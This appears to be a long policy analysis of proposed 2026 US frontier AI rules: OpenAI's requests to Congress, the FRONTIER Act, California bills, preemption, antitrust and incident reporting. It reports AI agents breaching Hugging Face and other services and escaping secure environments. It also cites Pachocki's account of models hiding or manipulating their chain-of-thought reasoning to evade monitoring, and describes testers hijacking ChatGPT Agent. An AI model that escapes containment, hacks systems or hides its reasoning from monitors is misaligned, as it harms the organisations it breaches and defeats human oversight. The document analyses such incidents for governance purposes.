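Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the share of work that people still do limits how much agents can speed up research. If agents do half the work, research can at most double in speed, however fast they are, because people still do the other half. If agents do 90%, the limit is tenfold, and at 99% it is a hundredfold. A regulator who counted only experiments could miss the point at which hardly any work still needed a person.

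Lehane asked Congress for such measurements but not for a law that would stop a company when the measurements reached a certain level. He wanted governments to set "shared safety bars" for slowing or stopping development but did not say who would enforce them in the United States.

### The alignment test and the duty to warn victims

*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's demands. Lehane said OpenAI had already applied such a gate to Astra. That gate comes before wider internal use, though readers would normally take "deployment" to mean public release. A legal gate would bind every frontier developer, including OpenAI, which can now weaken or abandon its own gate at will.

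Stanciuc correctly listed model monitoring as a demand. Lehane discussed it in a passage on industry standards, but wrote that developers "should be required" to watch for misaligned behaviour and to show that their safeguards work.

In the same passage he proposed that a company be required to notify another organisation promptly in writing if the company's model, during development or evaluation, got past that organisation's security controls and reached protected systems or data. The reporting rule proposed in the June blueprint covered only incidents involving deployed models, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, most of which was carried out by an unreleased prototype.

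The new duty would still not have covered the German wiki incident, because any visitor could edit that site and OpenAI's agents had no security controls to get past. Lehane left other serious incidents to federal reporting rules, and said OpenAI was still working out which ones those rules should cover.

### Lehane's reasons and Pachocki's essay

The post appeared the day after Coxon's thread, but Lehane did not mention Coxon. He also did not name any federal bill, referring only to "several serious frontier safety proposals" taking shape in Congress. He attributed the urgency to the capabilities of the new Astra model, early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

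OpenAI published that essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), on 6 September. Pachocki expected the current speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement. He wrote that developers grow AI more than they design it, by repeating a simple optimisation step with enormous amounts of computing. He added that they cannot fully describe how the result works. He considered generalisation the central problem of alignment, because a model that behaves well in training may behave badly in new situations. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other ways.

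OpenAI's main safeguard against this has been to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. It tries not to reward or punish that reasoning during training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. Pachocki reported that the method was becoming less reliable because models can now do more without writing out their reasoning and are getting better at manipulating what they do write. He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

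He thought the best argument for continuing quickly was that the world may need powerful aligned models to protect it from dangerous ones. But he wrote that this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also wanted companies' own safety commitments to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

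Pachocki's essay is the best evidence that OpenAI was already alarmed before Coxon resigned. Two days before the resignation, Pachocki, one of the most senior scientists in the industry, published much the same judgement about alignment that Hubinger would later give. Pachocki also went further than Lehane's requests to Congress, because a mandatory standard for continued development would require a company to stop if it fell short.

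OpenAI had already made most of its federal requests three months earlier. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the June blueprint appeared in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI probably took more than one night to prepare a post that endorses four state bills and explains its position on each. It may have published the post earlier than planned because of Coxon's thread, but there is no public evidence that it did.

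Lehane was not answering the senators' September calls either, most of which came the same day or later. On the day Lehane asked Congress for independent assessment, Blumenthal was demanding compulsory independent audits from OpenAI in a letter. He wrote that OpenAI appeared to be putting the "performance and profit" of its models first.

Pressure from Congress over the summer's incidents is a more plausible influence. The Next Web (2026) reported on 2 September that OpenAI had partly answered the House Democrats' 23 questions but had not sent them its logs, which Representative Greg Casar called deeply concerning. A week later the company asked Congress for clear rules on reporting incidents. One can call that request hypocritical, but the episode also shows why a rule was necessary, since OpenAI could decline to send logs that members of Congress had asked for in a letter.

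### OpenAI and the Senate talks

OpenAI came closest to the senators' position in the Commerce Committee talks, which it supported more than any other AI company did, according to Gold and Wu. This is a little surprising because the senators' draft reportedly included a federal power to block a model's release, and Altman had lobbied in June against pre-release approvals.

One explanation is that Lehane promised in his post to support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed". The power in the draft was also discretionary, so it would have troubled OpenAI much less than a requirement to get approval for every model. OpenAI may also have hoped to get the power removed. Since the senators never published a text, outsiders cannot tell which version OpenAI was supporting.

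### The FRONTIER Act

Lehane told lawmakers at a Washington roundtable that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, including its requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (15 September). He did not endorse the whole bill. Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026) reports that he told the sponsors OpenAI could support independent verification organisations.

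This was the first time OpenAI had backed a bill containing a federal mandate for third-party assessment. Both outlets described it as the first time the company had backed such a mandate at all, but OpenAI had already asked Congress in the June blueprint to require yearly audits and periodic technical assessments.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with four colleagues on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin says that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill sorts developers into three groups by size, and larger developers also take on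 the duties of smaller ones.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
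| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the past three years | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, with a report at least every six months |

An auditor would check whether the company follows its own safety framework, while a verification organisation would judge whether the framework is good enough. The verification organisation could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and its reviews would include models the company uses only internally. Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day for each violation. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

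In return for these duties, the bill would override new state requirements on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. States would keep their authority over protecting consumers and minors, according to the summary by BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service.

The verification organisations would have to apply a difficult standard. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. As with the duty of care in the Senate draft, the result would depend on the assessor's estimate of the risk. The bill does not resolve disagreements about that estimate, but the government could limit them through its licensing rules.

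King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far. King likes that it licenses assessors, who can update their methods, instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The coverage rules are less flexible because officials could raise the thresholds for computing and money but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing, those models could fall outside the law, and Congress would have to amend it to cover them.

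The bill also differs from what OpenAI had requested. Lehane wanted capability-based regulation, but the FRONTIER Act uses computing and money to decide whom it covers. That difference was evidently not a serious obstacle for him, and his phrase "well-resourced laboratories" suggests a test based on size. The secretary's emergency power is a bigger departure, since the blueprint had opposed letting federal evaluators block deployments. Reports of Lehane's endorsement mention the outside assessors but not that power.

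He supported the bill when it was not close to a vote. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no action by early September beyond referral to two House committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

### Reverse federalism and the California bills

While Congress waited, OpenAI encouraged the states to act, under a plan it calls "reverse federalism". Several states would first pass similar safety laws. Developers would then follow those rules nationwide, because running a separate version of a model for each state would be impractical. Finally, Congress would write the rules into federal law.

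OpenAI says it has backed the RAISE Act in New York, SB 315 in Illinois and SB 53 in California, as well as the independent audits proposed in a Massachusetts bill. But Stanciuc notes that the company originally opposed a California law it has since pushed to toughen. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the latest California bills, and said the recent jump in capabilities had made it reconsider.

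He endorsed four of them on 9 September:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would make AI auditors register and meet standards of independence and transparency.
- SB 1119 would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits for companion chatbots that children and teenagers use.
- AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic genes, or the machines that produce them, follow federal screening standards.

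SB 813 and AB 1405 matter most to the debate in Congress because any federal law requiring outside assessment will need enough qualified assessors. Lehane still preferred that Congress require the assessments, so that one set of rules would govern assessors' qualifications and their access to highly sensitive information.

Accounts conflict on whether Governor Newsom had signed any of the four bills by 9 September. Lehane wrote that day that all four had passed the legislature and were on their way to Newsom. Stanciuc reported the next day that Newsom had signed two of them on 8 September. If Stanciuc is right, Lehane's post was out of date when OpenAI published it. California's constitution gave the governor until 30 September to sign or veto bills still pending from the end of the session, and any he ignored would become law without his signature. Since the legislature had already voted,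 OpenAI's endorsement could influence only Newsom's decisions on bills he had not yet signed.

The contentious step of reverse federalism is the last one, in which federal law replaces state laws. In June, OpenAI said in both the blueprint and the policy agenda it published a day later that a comprehensive federal framework should preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. Lehane did not mention preemption in September. His statement that common rules need not mean "freezing requirements in place" would reassure the states for now, but he did not withdraw the June position. A state legislator could reasonably suspect that OpenAI was praising state laws that it hoped Congress would soon replace.

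### Whether the request serves OpenAI

Stanciuc warned that companies that ask for regulation usually want a particular kind. OpenAI's lobbying in June lends this some support. In *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026), people familiar with Altman's message said he was urging lawmakers to reject any requirement that models get federal approval before release. He wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists for testing.

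The blueprint takes the same approach. Federal experts would have to evaluate a model before its release, but the developer would make the final decision. It could release a model that had done badly as long as it published the findings and its response. If the testing office missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore make the requirement almost meaningless by underfunding the office.

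OpenAI had a respectable reason to oppose an approval power, as the forced shutdown of Anthropic's two models showed ten days after the blueprint appeared. But OpenAI could have proposed an approval power with published standards and a right of appeal, and it chose to leave the power out.

Critics also suspect that OpenAI wants rules it can already meet and smaller rivals cannot. OpenAI already monitors its models, publishes a safety framework and uses outside testers, but the harm to rivals is harder to see. A yearly audit costing $5 million would take a tenth of the revenue of a company earning $50 million a year, but the FRONTIER Act requires an audit only from developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and such a company can afford one. A stronger criticism is that these rules would cost OpenAI little and might persuade Congress that it did not need stricter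 ones.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has complicated the company's message on state laws. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) points out that he and the venture capital firm a16z back super PACs that want a national framework to override state AI rules. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. The best known of these, Leading the Future, announced in November 2025 that its first target would be Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, which OpenAI lists among the laws it has supported.

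Stan argues that OpenAI cares most about who writes the rules, and that this makes its seemingly contradictory positions consistent. That is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence. Brockman and OpenAI both favour an eventual federal law that displaces state laws, but they seem to disagree about whether states should legislate in the meantime. Brockman's donations are also his own rather than the company's, though few voters or state legislators would give much weight to that distinction.

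Lehane answered some of these criticisms in his post. He argued that frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules, so public standards and independent verification would reduce their power. He also said safety is good for business because people and institutions will not adopt technology they do not trust. The blueprint opposes blanket protection from liability, which a company mainly seeking to protect itself would have wanted. Lehane did not address the super PACs.

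Some independent readers gave OpenAI credit. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi took a "glass half full view" of its remarks on recursive self-improvement but complained that they did not convey the full scope of the problem. Congress could accept OpenAI's proposed audits and reporting rules without first settling the company's motives, and add a power to hold back dangerous models. OpenAI's response to that addition would be a better test of its sincerity than Lehane's post.

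### The antitrust question

Pachocki hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily, but doing so together might break antitrust law. Abdullahi (2026) reported on 14 September, in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*, that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal.

The antitrust concern is serious. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow its own work for any reason, but courts usually treat an agreement among rivals to produce less as illegal, whatever the rivals' motives. A promise by the leading developers to delay their next models looks much like such an agreement.

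Safety is a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that the engineers could not defend their rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. They would have to make that argument to Congress, as OpenAI was now doing.

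Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story of 19 September, describes a suit in which subscribers claim that the four companies coordinated a slowdown and so reduced the value of subscriptions. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) also identifies paid subscribers as the people the slowdown might have harmed.

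The plaintiffs said they did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. This concession is sensible because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that rivals may lobby the government together, even for a law that would restrict competition. To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, not just that several chief executives praised the idea in public. OpenAI began training a more powerful model on 28 August, which makes it harder to prove that a slowdown was already under way. Later in September, according to a Fortune headline, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure environment, but a company may pause on its own without antitrust risk.

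Besides seeking an answer to a legal question, the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the bid "moat-digging," which implies that the leading firms wanted to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) also called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

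A broad exemption would be dangerous even if the companies asked for it in good faith. The few leading firms could agree on how quickly to improve their products and describe any delay that suited them as a safety measure. The June blueprint contained a safer request, for "legal certainty" that developers could share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. Congress could permit those exchanges without letting companies agree on release dates.

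A mandatory federal rule would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey the same statute do not need an agreement with one another. OpenAI therefore has a practical reason to want legislation, whether its motive is safety or fear of falling behind.

### Anthropic's proposals

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July employees' letter on pacing AI, according to Notebookcheck. They differed over the Senate Commerce Committee talks, which Anthropic distrusted. Anthropic's position as a company was also distinct from its researchers' views. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, could commit the company, but Coxon had resigned and Hubinger was speaking as an employee.

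In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In November, in the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei outlined legislation for frontier developers. It would include:

- compulsory risk assessments and outside testing;
- evaluators working inside the laboratories;
- a government power to block risky training;
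- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one.

Amodei opposed a general pause.

The waiting period is the most original of these ideas because it would slow recursive self-improvement directly. If a new generation of models takes six months to build, a wait of two to three months would stretch each cycle to eight or nine months. If AI systems doing the research later cut the building time to one month, the same wait would make each cycle three or four times as long. Developers could complete at most about six cycles a year, however capable their models became. The rule would therefore have little effect while people still did most of the research, but a large one once AI took over most of it. Someone would have to define "much stronger", and a company could try to evade the wait by making many small improvements.

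Amodei's list is stricter than Lehane's requests to Congress. Lehane wanted the government to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, while Amodei wanted it to be able to intervene before training was finished. Amodei's list also seems stricter than Anthropic's position in the summer, when the company reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department a lasting power to seek injunctions. Anthropic may have objected only to the choice of agency or the terms, or Amodei may have changed his mind as the company's models improved.

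Anthropic has commercial interests too. Axios reported that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shaping regulation for its own benefit. The charge is harder to sustain against a power to block training, which could stop Anthropic's most valuable work as easily as a rival's.

As an experiment, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wanted the law to impose on everyone, which shows how much the company thinks it can do alone.

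## Where the proposals differ

Suppose an American company plans to release a frontier model in 60 days, and during a test the model breaks into another organisation's computers and copies private files. The break-in hurts nobody and does little damage. Training the model took more than 10^26 operations, and the company has signed the White House accord. The table shows what would happen under each proposal. "Open" marks a point that no published text or press report settles.

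| Proposal | Whom the company must tell | Who tests the model | Who can stop the release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Committee draft | Open | Government auditors, if the commerce secretary sends them | The government, though the company can go to federal court; open whether a judge must rule first | Open |
| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Nobody, unless the energy secretary asks | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Nobody, once the company has taken part in the testing | At least $1 million a day for refusing to take part; nothing for the break-in |
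| AI Safety Board bill (Warner) | Federal officials, within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security is in imminent danger | Reviewers, with access from day 15 | Open | Open |
| Sanders bill | Open; a new department would monitor the model throughout | The new department | The new department | Up to 20 years in prison and the end of the company for defying the ban or pause; open for the break-in |
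| White House accord | Its own board committee | The company; an outside auditor checks its controls | The company | None |
| OpenAI's request | The victim, promptly and in writing; federal reporting rules open | The Commerce Department's testing office and certified outside assessors | The company | Amounts open |

Only OpenAI's request would clearly entitle the victim to a warning. The victim needs one most urgently, so that it can change its passwords and look for anything the agents left behind. This break-in would meet the conditions Lehane set for such a warning.

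The break-in would count as an "adverse AI incident" under S. 2938. But the bill uses that term to define what the Energy Department would study, and does not require developers to report such incidents. Officials who did not ask might learn of the break-in from the press.

In this case, Warner's deadlines would require the company to give reviewers access by day 15 but let it wait until day 30 to report the break-in, so the reviewers might spend two weeks testing a model without knowing that it had already hacked someone. His weaker July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), made incident reports voluntary and set a fine of at least $100,000 a day for releasing a model without first giving the National Security Agency access. It also gave offenders seven days to fix the violation after a notice from the attorney general. A company could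 therefore release a model without giving access, wait for the notice, and then avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the agency access.

The Sanders bill is the only one under which the company would almost certainly miss its release date. Sanders and Casar would also have the new department supervise the removal of a model's ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. Removing that ability would be hard, because a model that can find security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Developers mostly train models to refuse requests for such attacks, which leaves the ability in place, as OpenAI showed in July when it weakened the refusals in a test.

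The break-in would violate the accord, in which the companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack other systems. The Straits Times reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but the accord gives nobody outside a company the power to delay its releases.

### Who sets the standard

The proposals differ over who writes the safety standard, who tests the model against it, and who decides what happens if the model fails. OpenAI's blueprint has federal experts test the model but lets the developer decide whether to release it. The accord leaves nearly everything to the companies, and Basu summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In the ARI letter, a coalition told Senate leaders it wanted the government to write the standards and independent auditors to check them.

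The companies' best argument is that they know their models and can update a test faster than an agency can. But a company that writes its own standard can relax it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from its safety policy in February.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their unenforced commitments to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was about half that available. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study could score only what companies had made public, so some may have better security than their scores suggest, but promises are of limited use to outsiders who cannot check them.

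The same problem affects the federal testing programme that Trump created in June. According to LaCasse, more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the details, which it had outlined only to a few technology companies. Without seeing the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has met them.

Outside testers have found security weaknesses that developers missed. In 2025 the Commerce Department's testing office found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The government testers combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, took control of the computer it was using in about half of their attempts, and could pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Britain's AI Security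 Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although this took experts more than seven hours on one model, compared with ten minutes on a model released six months earlier.

These results from voluntary arrangements support testing by outsiders. They are weaker evidence for letting the government write the standards, since a good tester can work to a company's standard. Mandatory testing matters when a company would rather not let outsiders in, or would show them only part of the system.

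This difference matters less if the testers have no staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, and it applies equally to the Commerce Committee draft, which depends on an office having auditors to send.

A fairly simple experiment would show how much companies miss. Let a company and an outside team test the same model separately, and then compare their lists of flaws. If the company finds *a* flaws, the outsiders find *b*, and *c* flaws are on both lists, the total number is roughly

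N ≈ (a × b) / c

S. 2938 provides for blind evaluations by third parties, which could make it possible to estimate a model's total number of flaws by comparing those the company finds with those outsiders find. Biologists count fish in a lake in much the same way. If the company finds 20 flaws, the outsiders find 15, and 10 of those are the same, the model has about 30, of which the two teams have found 25. If only 3 are the same, it has about 100, and 68 are still undiscovered. The estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the flaws that are easiest to find.

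This dispute hardly depends on whether people believe AI could cause human extinction. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent would have let a thief impersonate a customer, which is a reason to want outside testers even if AI could never threaten humanity.

### A federal floor or a ceiling

Federal preemption can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which stops them from going further. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, and most states set a higher one. Congress set something close to a ceiling for medical devices in 1976, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that patients could not use state law to demand more safety from a device that federal regulators had approved.

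States could adopt stricter AI rules under a federal floor but not under a federal ceiling. For example, if federal law gave developers 72 hours to report a break-in, New York could require a report within 24 hours only if the federal rule were a floor. The Commerce Committee draft would set a ceiling for certain risks. The ARI letter asked for a floor, and S. 2938 has no clause on this.

The best argument for a ceiling is that a developer makes one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state would in practice set the rule for the other 49, whose voters had no say in it. States also lack the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Cruz has long complained of what Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described as a "chaotic patchwork" of state laws.

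State measures on frontier models are so far fairly consistent. CSIS found that the California, New York and Illinois measures, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, share core priorities. The first three had become law by October, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The clearest difference is in the deadlines for reporting incidents. New York allows 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days but only 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger. A developer could satisfy both states with one procedure that followed whichever deadline came first. State laws on chatbots, hiring and faked images vary more, but the Commerce Committee draft is about catastrophic risks, so their variety is a poor reason for its ceiling.

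The best argument for a federal floor is that under a ceiling, no state could make up for a weak standard from Congress, or for a strong one that a commerce secretary never used. Correcting the mistake would take another act of Congress, and Congress had not yet passed a first one. Senators have been wary of blocking state laws before. In July 2025 they voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Dario Amodei had called the original ten-year version of the moratorium "too blunt".

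Later offers were more modest. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, federal reviews of new frontier models would have been voluntary. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, noted that Trahan had long supported stronger oversight and had accepted broad preemption as a compromise. The Future of Privacy Forum found that much of the draft closely tracked state laws, which gave states something in return for preemption. But states that already had those rules would have gained little, and would have lost the power to improve them for three years.

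California's experience could eventually help settle the argument, but the state's first official summary of incident reports under SB 53 is not due until January 2027. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that enforcement would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, lists protection for whistleblowers at AI labs among its main features. In an early case that fits the prediction, a watchdog called the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model without safeguards promised in the company's own framework, which would breach SB 53. OpenAI said it had complied.

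The legislators behind the state laws did not think them sufficient either. After the Hugging Face breach, Wiener and his counterparts in New York and Illinois asked the companies for an independently verified agreement to pace the development of more powerful models, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the same office. Their request weakens the claim that states are already handling the problem adequately, but it doesn't show that a weaker federal rule would be better.

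A narrow federal ceiling on state rules could give each side most of what it wants. It would override state rules only on risks the federal law covers, only once the federal standard was working, and only for a fixed period. An open-ended ceiling that took effect at signing would leave a gap in regulation while an agency wrote its rules. Someone who fears extinction could reasonably take either side, preferring one strict national law or fifty chances of getting a strict state law.

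### When the rules should begin

A rule that applies only after a model is released would not have covered the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach. Lehane seems to have accepted this, since the notice to victims he proposed covers "development or evaluation".

Rules on internal use have precedents. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June House draft would have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, much as the state laws do. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which followed in July, lists a model "evading control" of its developer as one route to catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of that bill's four triggers for an incident report require no harm. A developer that lost control of a model would have to report it within 72 hours even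 if no harm had occurred yet. California, by contrast, requires a report on a loss of control only when it causes death or injury.

A reportable incident is hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure left a similar term undefined, and that the term still had no settled definition four years later. If a laboratory runs a million agent tests a month, a definition that covers one run in 100,000 produces ten reports, which officials can read, but one that covers one run in 1,000 produces a thousand, and the serious ones may go unread. A good test would be whether the model reached a computer that its developer does not own, because engineers can usually tell that from their logs.

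People can support such reports without believing that AI could cause human extinction. As an illustration, if a report costs a company $20,000 in staff time and a timely warning can save a victim $1 million, the rule pays for itself when one report in fifty leads to such a saving. OpenAI's agents entered accounts at several services besides Hugging Face, and each of those services clearly could have used a warning. Airlines report near misses for similar reasons.

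The case for stronger controls on development depends more on what one expects from AI. A government power to stop a training run, or to keep a company from using a model for its own research, would be expensive and would expose trade secrets to officials. People who share Hubinger's worry about recursive self-improvement will think the power is worth these drawbacks, while people who think language models will soon stop improving will see little reason to intervene before customers can use them. The exception is tests of hacking ability, where the summer's breaches are enough to justify compulsory isolation and monitoring.

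Incident reports would also supply the evidence that this dispute lacks. After two or three years, officials could count how many serious incidents involved unreleased models. If nearly all did, as in the summer of 2026, a law that applied only after release would be hard to defend. The companies already know most of the answer, but only some have published their incidents.

### The lead over China

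The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the most advanced American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Other measures of the American lead differ. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one had shrunk from 9.3% to 1.7% in about a year on a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's testing office found a wider gap on harder work. The best American model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. So ordinary users may hardly notice the American lead, but it might matter a great deal to the military. None of these measurements covers either country's unreleased models.

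The size of the gap does not show how much a rule would slow American companies. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so its requirement to publish safety plans evidently did not stop American companies from releasing new models. These releases provide some evidence about the effects of transparency rules, but almost none about the effects of a law that requires federal approval.

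It will be hard to get better evidence by watching the gap. If the gap varies between 4 and 14 months for other reasons, such as chip supply, an extra delay of 45 days would be too small to detect. It would be more practical to record how many days each review added and whether engineers stopped work on the next model in the meantime. Warner's board or the Commerce Department could publish this information within a year.

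Some rules could protect America's lead. A thief who copies a model's weights gets in one night what took the developer months and a lot of money, and most of the companies that Wang and colleagues scored had published nothing that earned them a mark for protecting their weights. A security requirement would slow American companies a little, but it would slow Chinese spies more. Lehane applied his point about trust to the race, writing that America "cannot win the AI era on capability alone", but he cited no figures. Trust probably does matter to banks and hospitals, though it matters less to the many users who choose whichever model is cheapest or best.

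An agreement with China would have to include a way to verify compliance. During Xi's visit, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement "on basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reported. Brendan Steinhauser, whose group declined to endorse Sanders's ban, had asked three weeks earlier for a deal that was "enforceable" and "verifiable". Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre more easily than find out what the chips were computing, so a limit on the size of training runs would probably be easier to verify than a promise about a model's behaviour.

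Of the four disputes, this one depends most on the risk of extinction, since a lead is worth little if it ends in systems nobody can control. The disagreement matters much less for a 45-day review, which can be worth having for its effect on hacking and weapons alone.
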